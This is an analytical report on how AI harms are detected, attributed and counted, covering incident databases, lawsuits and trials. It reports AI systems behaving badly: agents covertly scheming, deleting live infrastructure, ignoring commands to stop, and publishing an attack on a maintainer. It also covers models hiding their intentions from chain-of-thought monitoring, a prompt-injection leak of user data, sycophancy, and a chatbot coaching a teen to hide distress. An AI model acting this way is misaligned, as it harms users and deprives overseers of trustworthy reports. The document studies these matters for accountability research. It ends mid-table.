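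Scientific papers also cite their sources, but hardly anyone looks up every reference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to existing works. Some references failed to match even before AI chatbots, because of formatting errors or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers attributed only the increase above that earlier rate to AI. They estimated that four large collections of papers would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. Their method estimates the total but can't identify which references are fake.

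Most of these references got past moderators, editors and peer reviewers. An estimated 78.8 percent of the nonexistent references submitted to the preprint site arXiv passed moderation, though its moderators don't set out to audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, where 85.3 percent of the invented references remained after editing and peer review.

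The 2,334 court decisions and the 146,932 references can't be compared as rates, since one decision may cover many fake citations and the two fields produce very different amounts of text. Nobody has measured what share of invented precedents courts miss. Courts plausibly catch a larger share of fake citations than journals do, because an opponent has a reason to check. A made-up figure in a consultant's memo is much harder to check than a reference, because there is no index of true statements to compare it with.

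### A bias that no single patient could see

Checking one case thoroughly doesn't always reveal a harm. Many US hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The product gave every patient a risk score, and patients in the top 3 percent were automatically considered for the programme.

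The software predicted the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. It did not use race. But Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software ranked them as needing less care. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Without that gap, Black patients would have made up 46.5 percent of those selected, instead of 17.7 percent.

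An invented example shows why no patient could have noticed. Suppose the software selects 30 of 100 white patients and 20 of 100 Black patients who are just as ill. It turns down 80 Black patients, 10 more than the 70 it would have turned down if it had treated both groups alike. Nobody can tell which 10 lost out because of the bias. Each of the 80 sees only that the hospital didn't offer them a place, and most white patients see the same thing.

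Doctors could hardly have noticed the bias either, since they saw one plausible score at a time. Comparing the predictions with the bills would not have revealed it, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both races. The researchers found the bias because they had the scores of nearly 50,000 patients, along with their race and separate measures of their health. The data covered 2013 to 2015 and the study came out in 2019, so the bias had been present for at least four years. Even this study measured only who was passed over, not how that affected their health.

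### Persuasion by accounts that posed as people

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that they used dozens of accounts. The researchers wanted to know how well AI could change people's minds, and they told no one on the forum because they thought disclosure would make the study impossible.

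The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content. The moderators' notice, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists some of the identities the AI assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second AI model guessed each target's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the first could tailor its argument.

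A reader who found one of these comments convincing had no reason to suspect anything. Reddit's administrators had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms, but 13 were still active when the moderators published their list. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025 because their approved study plan included a disclosure step. The moderators, who had not known about it, notified ordinary members about a month later. A company or government running the same kind of campaign would have no such step in its plans, and one disclosed experiment gives no basis for estimating how many others there are.

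People disagree about how much harm this experiment did. The university's ethics commission described the risks as minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen and said it had caused harm, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Members could suffer that loss of trust only once they learned the truth, but if the manipulation was itself a harm, it had gone on for months without their knowing.

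### Harm with no date

Dependency on a chatbot develops gradually. A teenager talks to an AI companion a little longer each week and sees friends a little less, and there is never a single event for a parent to report or a newspaper to cover.

For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. They counted only discrete events or episodes that had become public, and gradual harm rarely fits that definition. About a third of the incidents involved the sexualisation of a child (316) or sexual exploitation (131), while 79, about 6 percent, involved addiction or compulsive use. The researchers warn against concluding that sexualisation outweighs dependency, because dependency builds up in private.

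They recorded no incidents in some of their categories, including desensitisation and, among wider harms, the erosion of trust in public information. These zeros don't show that the harms are rare, because such incidents would be missing from the data even if they were common. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as an absence of harm among the basic problems with incident counts.

Slow harm mostly enters the record when it ends in a sudden event. In a 2024 case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI, and the relationship came to light because of his death. Jiao and colleagues point out that such an exchange can end in harm even if no single message is unsafe, so a filter that checks messages one at a time can miss it. They also gave each incident only one code for harm to the individual.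 They coded this one as loss of life, so even in this case the boy's dependency on the chatbot doesn't appear in the count of harms. A boy who withdrew from his friends over the same months but survived would probably not appear in the record at all.

Researchers could look for dependency by following a group of children for years and repeatedly asking the same questions. No number of incident reports can replace such a study.

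### Harm that the user hides

When someone deliberately misuses AI, that person knows about the harm from the start but has good reason to keep quiet. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so they could not have seen a warning or a consent request in it. The images then spread through the students' messaging groups. If the students had kept the images on their own phones, the girls might never have found out.

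Jiao and colleagues listed malicious use as the main failure in 228 of their 1,331 incidents. These are only the cases that became known, and the share that stays hidden is unknown. It probably varies a lot with the kind of misuse. Someone who makes fake images to humiliate a classmate has to show them to somebody, but someone who makes them for private use doesn't. A hacker who uses AI to break into a company's network also benefits if the company never notices.

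### Visible AI harms and quiet aviation harms

Many AI harms are easy to see. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The student knew at once that the detector was wrong, and anyone who looked at the bag could confirm it. The same collection of incidents includes a robot that knocked a child to the ground in a shopping centre. Like air crashes, these harms were sudden and physical, and they happened in front of people who knew what should have happened instead.

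Some harms in aviation also go unnoticed. Most airliners supply the cabin with air drawn from the engines' compressors, and a faulty seal can let engine oil leak into it. Airliners generally have no sensors for this contamination, so the crew has to rely on smell. A passenger who gets off with a headache will probably blame tiredness or dehydration. Experts also disagree about whether such exposure can cause lasting illness, so they would not agree on which cases to count even if passengers reported every symptom.

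Cosmic radiation is stronger at cruising altitude than on the ground. If it gives some crew members cancer, no doctor can tell those cases from the ones that would have occurred anyway. Extra cases could show up only in a comparison between large numbers of crew and other people, much as the bias in the hospital software did.

The aviation industry counts nearly every airliner crash but has no reliable count of the people made ill by cabin air. The same regulators and legal duties cover both, so the difference comes from the kind of harm. Comparing airline crashes with chatbot dependency therefore means comparing a visible harm with a hidden one, as well as one technology with another. A larger share of AI's harm than of aviation's may still be hidden, because so much of what AI produces is text, advice and decisions about people, but nobody has measured that share for either technology.

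## How can a harm be traced to an AI system?

Once someone has noticed a harm, the next stage in the reporting chain is attribution, which involves three separate questions:

1. Did anyone use an AI system?
2. Did its output play a part in what happened?
3. Would the harm have happened anyway?

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can mix two medicines, gets a wrong answer, and falls ill after taking both. His chat history shows that he asked, but the answer contributed to his illness only if he acted on it. He may have taken the medicines before asking. Or a pharmacist may have already given him the same bad advice, in which case he might have fallen ill even without the chatbot.

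The last question is about counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the AI system. Nobody can observe this difference in a single case, because the events happen only once, with the AI system involved.

### When removing one cause changes nothing

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well for the Baltimore student whom police handcuffed over a bag of chips, because nobody would have called the police without the detector's false alert.

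The but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, fails when several causes would each have been enough. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if either its credit model or its loan officer rejects the application, and both wrongly reject the same one. Either rejection alone would have stopped the loan, so the test wrongly implies that neither caused the refusal.

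The Minnesota Supreme Court faced this problem in 1920, in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*. A fire started by the railway had probably merged with another fire before it reached the plaintiff's land. The court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more exact test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under his test, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. The credit model counts as a cause because its negative result and the bank's rule were together enough for a refusal, and the rule alone was not.

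The choice of test can change the count. If the model and the officer both wrongly reject the same 100 people, Wright's test attributes 100 refusals to the model and the but-for test attributes none. Wright's test is better for deciding whether the model contributed to the harm. But a bank that wants to know how many of these people would get loans if it switched the model off needs the but-for test.

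### What a relative risk says about one person

For many harms, the only evidence about what would have happened anyway comes from comparing groups. Let RR, the relative risk, be the risk of a harm among people exposed to something, divided by the risk among similar people who were not exposed. The share of exposed cases that are in excess of the number expected without the exposure is

excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

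Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 people would suffer some harm in a year without using a certain AI system, and 30 in every 10,000 suffer it when they use it. RR is then 1.5. Ten of the 30 cases are excess, which is a third, and the formula gives the same answer (0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3). But we can't tell from these figures which ten they are. All 30 people used the system and were harmed, so in any one case the user and the company can both truthfully say that the AI may or may not have caused the harm.

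American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a court treats the excess fraction as the probability that the exposure caused a given person's case, that probability exceeds 50 percent only when RR is above 2. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about birth defects and a drug for morning sickness. The court required statistical evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, because the plaintiffs had no other evidence to distinguish their own cases from birth defects with other causes.

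This rule can give odd results. With an RR of 1.5, all 30 people in the example would lose, including the 10 the system harmed. With an RR of 2.5, 50 people would be harmed and all of them could win, although 20 would have been harmed without the system.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a deeper objection in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988). The formula counts excess cases, which may not be the same as the cases the exposure helped cause. The table shows three ways an AI system could raise the number of cases from 20 to 30.

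| Effect of the AI system | Cases it caused or hastened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Causes 10 new cases and affects no others | 10 | 33% |
| Prevents 8 cases and causes 18 new ones | 18 | 60% |
| Causes 10 new cases and makes the other 20 happen sooner | 30 | 100% |

RR is 1.5 in every row. If the comparison between the groups is fair, the excess fraction is therefore only a minimum for the probability of causation, and an RR below 2 doesn't show that the exposure probably played no part. An exposure can cause harm even when the RR is 1. For example, a chatbot that talked ten people out of suicide and ten others into it would leave the total unchanged. Greenland and Robins presented this argument to lawyers in *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000). They concluded that epidemiological data usually can't give the probability courts want without further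 assumptions about how the exposure causes harm.

A fair comparison is also hard to make. People who confide in a chatbot late at night may be lonelier or more depressed than people who don't, which would raise their suicide risk regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

### Lawsuits over suicides after chatbot use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, they sued its maker, OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), Raine mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations, and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

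The parents' *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Some are strict liability claims, and for those the parents need not prove that OpenAI was careless, but they must still prove that a defect contributed to the death. According to a lawyers' article on Mondaq, they also allege that the chatbot failed to disengage and that a design meant to keep people talking conflicted with its safety protocols.

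OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said Raine had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI also named "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes. The Decoder reported that the company accused the family of quoting selected excerpts and gave the court the complete transcripts under seal.

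Both sides' figures can be accurate. The logs show that Raine used ChatGPT and what it replied. They are also strong evidence on whether its replies played a part in his death, though people can read the same replies differently. They can't show what he would have done without those replies. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide, and a bad reply may matter most to someone already at risk.

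Whether the chatbot harmed Raine also depends on what it is compared with. With no chatbot, he would have received neither the harmful replies nor the referrals to help. In a claim of defective design, the comparison is usually with a safer version of the same product, such as one that ended the conversation. A court could find that the safer version would have saved him, without deciding whether ChatGPT as a whole left him worse off than having no chatbot.

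Other plaintiffs stress that the harm was foreseeable. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents several families, argues that another user's death was a foreseeable result of releasing a humanlike product without enough testing. This is relevant to whether OpenAI should have acted differently, but it doesn't establish that doing so would have prevented the death.

Even a large number of suicides among chatbot users would not by itself show that chatbots contributed to them. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show signs of suicidal planning, and some of them would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect.

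### What the courts have decided

The most far-reaching early ruling came in the Character.AI case, over the 14-year-old whose relationship with a chatbot came to light after his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead, including wrongful death. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025), she held that the app could be considered a product for product liability purposes. The family never had to prove their case, because in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this and several other families' suits. The filings contained no admission of liability, Fortune (2026) reported.

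At the end of that month, a San Francisco judge coordinated the California cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, so they could share evidence and legal rulings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 lawsuits, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12.

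In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who had killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had argued that the state proceedings covered the same ground, but Seeborg found that the overlap was not enough, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News reported that he also accused the company of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law". His ruling was about which court should hear the case, and neither it nor Conway's decision determined whether a chatbot had caused a death.

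The number of suits has grown quickly. In July 2026 there were about two dozen against OpenAI, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the California judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In two days that October, OpenAI faced 13 new complaints, eight from state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state might win on that charge without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death.

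Lawyers for a 13-year-old girl sued Google in November over its Gemini chatbot, which she had used on a school laptop. They allege that the chatbot helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family (EdTech Law Center, *Emma v. Google*, 2026). If so, it also made the harm harder to detect.

A rising number of lawsuits shows that more families have found a chat history and hired a lawyer. The count leaves out deaths where the family never unlocked the phone, and it may include some that had causes other than an AI system.

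### Trials that compare people with and without AI

A randomised controlled trial can measure an AI system's counterfactual contribution across a group. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI. The two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the AI.

Researchers have used such trials to measure uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do something from using AI, with biology as the main concern. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI chatbots and the internet, and the other only the internet. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the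 internet-only group, or about four people and five people. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. By the excess-fraction formula, an RR of 1.4 would mean that about 29 percent of the AI group's successes were excess. At the top of the range, it would be 62 percent, while at the bottom, AI would have made success less likely. The trial therefore doesn't show whether AI helped.

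Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much bigger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested novices on questions and problems on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The most likely reason for the difference is that AI helps more with knowledge than with unfamiliar manual work, though the two trials also differed in their tasks and scoring. Both used models that are now well behind the best available, so neither measures current uplift.

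Trials of persuasion have been much larger. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Conversations with the models shifted people's opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025) describes a similar experiment that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran before the 2024 US presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

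The trials measure average effects, so they can't show whether the AI changed any one participant's mind. The harder problem is applying the results to real use. Paid volunteers finish political conversations that many people at home would quit after a sentence, and they report their opinions on a scale, which is not the same as voting. The novices in the biology trials had no wish to hurt anyone, while a real attacker might have more patience or training but might also run into safeguards or get caught.

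A trial estimates the effect of using an AI system under the trial's own conditions. It doesn't show how many people try to do harm with AI, and estimating the number of harms requires knowing how much people use the system outside the trial, which is usually unknown. Some harms will never be studied in a trial. For example, no ethics board would let researchers randomly assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot suspected of encouraging suicide.

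### Attacks in which police searched the devices

On January 1, 2025, a soldier shot himself and blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Within a week, police searching his electronic records announced that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May, a man died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. An FBI affidavit against a man accused of supplying him with materials cited records of the bomber researching explosives in an AI chat application.

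In both cases the records show whether the AI system was used, but much less about anything else. OpenAI said that in the Las Vegas case ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. This suggests the attacker could have done the same without ChatGPT, which may be right. But public information can still take time and skill to find, so a chatbot could help an attacker without telling him anything secret.

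Investigators found the chats because bombings lead to exhaustive searches, which most crimes don't. Suppose that one in five bombers and one in five online fraudsters use AI, and that police search the devices of nine in ten bombers but only one in 1,000 fraudsters. Police would then find AI use in 18 percent of the bombings and 0.02 percent of the frauds. Someone comparing only these figures would conclude that bombers use AI far more often than fraudsters, although both groups use it at the same rate.

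The two bombings therefore show that attackers have consulted chatbots, but not how often. An estimate would require at least the number of attackers whose devices police searched for AI chats without finding any, and police rarely announce when they find nothing. Traced cases could also become more common simply because detectives learn to look for chat histories.

Investigators will also learn less over time from the mere fact that a suspect used AI. More than a billion people now use it, so a suspect's phone will often contain a chatbot, just as it contains a search engine. What the suspect asked and what they did with the answer will matter more.

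### Harms wrongly blamed on AI

Harms can also be wrongly attributed to an AI system. In April 2021 two men died when a Tesla crashed and burned in Spring, Texas. A local constable said that nobody had been driving, and news coverage around the world pointed to Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. The NTSB, which also investigates some road crashes, concluded in 2023 that the driver had been at the wheel and that Autopilot had not been in use. It blamed the driver's speed and intoxication. Without the car's data and a security video that showed him getting into the driver's seat, the constable's account might not have been corrected.

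People can also mistake human work for AI output. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written. A school that relied on such a detector would record many cases of AI cheating that never happened, mostly among non-native English speakers.

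Some harms are falsely attributed to AI systems, so a recorded count is not necessarily a minimum. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms as well as proven ones, which is reasonable because waiting for proof would exclude nearly every chatbot suicide case. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by the database's editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes one of the classification schemes applied to the database, which separates known technical causes from those that are only likely or possible. Readers can count incidents with and without the uncertain causes to see how much the total depends on guesswork.

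### The records an investigator needs

Air crash investigators can read a flight recorder, but investigators of incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers, need several sources. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of information they would need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases usually lack the sensitive parts of this information, such as the agent's browsing history and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

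If an agent emails a user's private data to a stranger, an outside observer may not be able to tell whether the cause was a user's mistake, a fault in the agent or an attack. An investigator might find in the activity log that the agent had just opened a web page with hidden instructions to send the data, a trick called prompt injection. The investigator might then learn from the system's documentation that its developer had no adequate filter for such instructions. With access to the same system, the investigator could also run a but-for test, which is impossible with a person, by repeating the task without the malicious page to see whether the leak still happens. If the agent repeatedly behaved well, that would be good evidence that the page caused the leak.

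For the test to work, the investigator needs the version of the system involved in the harm. In April 2025 an update made the model behind ChatGPT excessively flattering, and Ezell and colleagues note that even OpenAI was not sure why. It suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial caused the problem in combination. Someone who used ChatGPT that week was using a different system from the one that had the same name a month earlier. The hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot can also change suddenly. In May 2025 one such change led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

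An AI agent isn't cleared of blame just because its written reasoning, or chain of thought, looks innocent. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to hide its intentions.

Without good records, it can be unclear when an AI system began to affect decisions. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues write that it is unclear exactly when the faulty components entered the decision process. It is therefore also unclear which of the earliest accusations the algorithm could have influenced.

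## What do public AI incident databases show, and does a rising count mean more harm?

The main public lists of AI incidents draw mostly on news stories, so even a harm that someone has noticed and traced to an AI system usually goes unlisted unless a journalist writes about it. The lists show that certain kinds of harm happen, often in useful detail. Their totals are rising fast, but totals also rise when more people use AI, when reporters take more interest, or when an editor finds time to go through old stories.

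### How an event gets onto each list

The AI Incident Database relies on reports that anyone can submit through a web form, and an editor decides whether each one qualifies. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions by the first half of 2026, of which 123 named contributors sent 4,932. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some actively search for them. For a report to be included, contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

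Editors group reports of the same event into one incident, so a story that runs in 50 newspapers should still count once. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, it held 962 incidents drawn from 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. By September 2026 the newest incident had the ID number 1697, which may not exactly match the total number of incidents.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software instead of volunteers. It gets its articles from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A language model then labels each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. An incident has led to harm,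 directly or indirectly, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm. Of the 14,530 entries that Mengesha and colleagues found, 5,312 were hazards.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applies its hazard label broadly. In September 2026, it included a UN official's warning about the risks of AI and two separate entries, both dated September 12, about the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI calling for slower AI development. Duplicates are common because the software merges related articles only within a rolling four-day window. An incident that returns to the news months later because of a lawsuit can become a new entry.

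The monitor's total can also go down. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry was from September 14, 2026, and about 17,048 when the newest was from September 16 (OECD). This drop of nearly 600 must come from a change in how the monitor processes or displays its entries, since the number of past events can't fall. By early October the total was about 18,100 (OECD).

A third list, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), works much like the AI Incident Database. According to Richards and colleagues, it held hundreds of cases in 2025, mostly from news and trade media, with public submissions and editorial review. It also covers controversies.

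MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database under five schemes, and adds no events of its own. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study comparing eight models with expert human reviewers. Better classification makes the incidents easier to sort, but it can't identify incidents missing from the database.

### Searching social media instead of the news

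In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to find cases of AI scheming without relying on news reports. They define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't want. Because people who catch an AI system behaving this way often post a screenshot, the researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

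The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from the five months starting October 12, 2025. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420, and a stronger model scored these on a scale up to 9. The researchers kept the 895 that scored at least 5. A score that high meant that the post contained clear evidence and that scheming, or something related to it, was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. After merging reports of the same event and removing experiments, they had 698 incidents.

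Most of these incidents did little harm or harm that was easy to undo. In one of the worse cases, a coding agent deleted live infrastructure that held two and a half years of student submissions. In the highest-scoring case, an agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer of a popular software library after he rejected code it had offered.

The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left only 182. On 52 test posts, the model's scores agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than two experts agreed with each other. That is reassuring about the scoring, but a model and an expert can give the same score to a faked screenshot.

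Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI by a factor of 1.3, so more talk about AI can't easily explain the whole rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say AI systems may have become more prone to scheming, or people may have used agents more, but users may also have posted better evidence. Choosing between these explanations would require at least knowing how many people used AI agents each month.

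The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The OECD's monitor has a single entry for those 306 incidents, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026), because its software treats the news about them as one event.

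### What the news leaves out

Events in small countries and languages other than English often go unnoticed abroad. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), an editor of the AI Incident Database, describes noticing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, then reading the local press and working backwards. Kosovo has fewer than 2 million people, but 15 of the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026 concern it, including 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence operations. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. An equally careful search in other small countries might find just as many cases.

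Fame probably also affects which incidents get reported. One of the X study's incidents involved an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while ignoring its user's commands to stop. The AI Incident Database appears to list the same event, in an entry that names the user as Meta's director of AI alignment. A journalist would probably prefer that story to one about the same mishap at an unknown firm.

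It is harder to show that the databases over-represent famous companies. At least 8 of the 11 entries that Atherton groups under chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks name ChatGPT or its underlying model. But ChatGPT also had roughly 60 to 75 percent of web traffic to the main AI platforms in the period that Mengesha and colleagues studied, so its share of the entries could reflect heavy use as much as press attention.

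Mengesha et al. and Shaffer Shane et al. expect news to favour novel and dramatic harms, particularly deaths. This is mostly an argument from how journalism works, but the counts are consistent with it. Atherton lists 11 new entries on AI agents, cybersecurity and misuse for May to July 2026, while the Loss of Control Observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July. Part of the gap comes from different rules for what counts as an incident, since an AI system can ignore an instruction without harming anyone. Some agent incidents from late July also missed the cut-off for Atherton's list. News selection may also contribute, since few newspapers would report that a coding assistant lied about fixing a bug.

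*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured how coverage of AI risks varies between countries. It used 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Social, economic and environmental risks received the most attention overall, but their share of coverage was much smaller in Indian and Israeli outlets than in those of the other four countries. Risks from how people interact with AI, including overreliance on it, received less attention.

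Real differences in harm may partly explain why coverage differs between countries, but they explain differences within one country less well. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental risks. A database that took more of its articles from one side would give a different picture of AI harm in the United States. The study doesn't show how coverage differs in other languages, and it left out articles behind paywalls.

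OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some have a growing share of the coverage, some have a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme's share can shrink even while the harm it describes grows, because the shares must add up to 100 percent.

### What the databases are good for

Journalists can publish what a company would rather hide, which gives news a great advantage over companies' own reports. Allaham and colleagues point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which investigative journalists helped to expose. Atherton's search also preserved Kosovan cases that the international press had hardly covered.

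Richards and colleagues accept that the AI Incident Database has not achieved its original aim of teaching engineers to avoid each other's mistakes, because news stories rarely contain enough technical detail. They argue that it is still valuable for showing who takes responsibility after a harm and who doesn't.

Of the 962 incidents studied, only 48 had a formal public response from a developer, a deployer or another party. Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew little or no formal response, while deepfakes by unknown people drew the strongest demands for new laws. There was also tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI received more substantial responses than individual users did.

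This use of the database doesn't require a complete count, since researchers can compare similar incidents that did and didn't draw a response. But media coverage can still bias the results. A company's apology to one customer may never make the news, in which case the database would show no response. The findings are best read as describing public accountability in cases the press covered.

### How the count can triple while AI becomes safer to use

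The AI Incident Database is adding entries about twice as fast as it did in 2024. The table combines Atherton's figures for 2026 with those in Atherton's earlier roundups (2024, 2025 and February 2026). The figure for February to April 2026 comes from the difference in incident numbers between two roundups.

| Period | New incident numbers | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2024 | 46 | 23 |
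| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |

These figures show when editors added the incidents, which may be years after they happened. In September 2026, editors added to the database the case of a Kansas police officer arrested in 2022 for using licence-plate readers to track his wife. Additions to the AI Incident Database in early 2026 include Croatian deepfakes from 2023 and 2024. Without the 15 Kosovo entries, the last row would average 44 a month instead of 49.

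Even in a list sorted by the date of the harm, the count would still be the product of use, harm per use and the chance that a harm is counted. In this invented example, it triples:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 250 million | × 2.5 |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 6 | × 0.6 |
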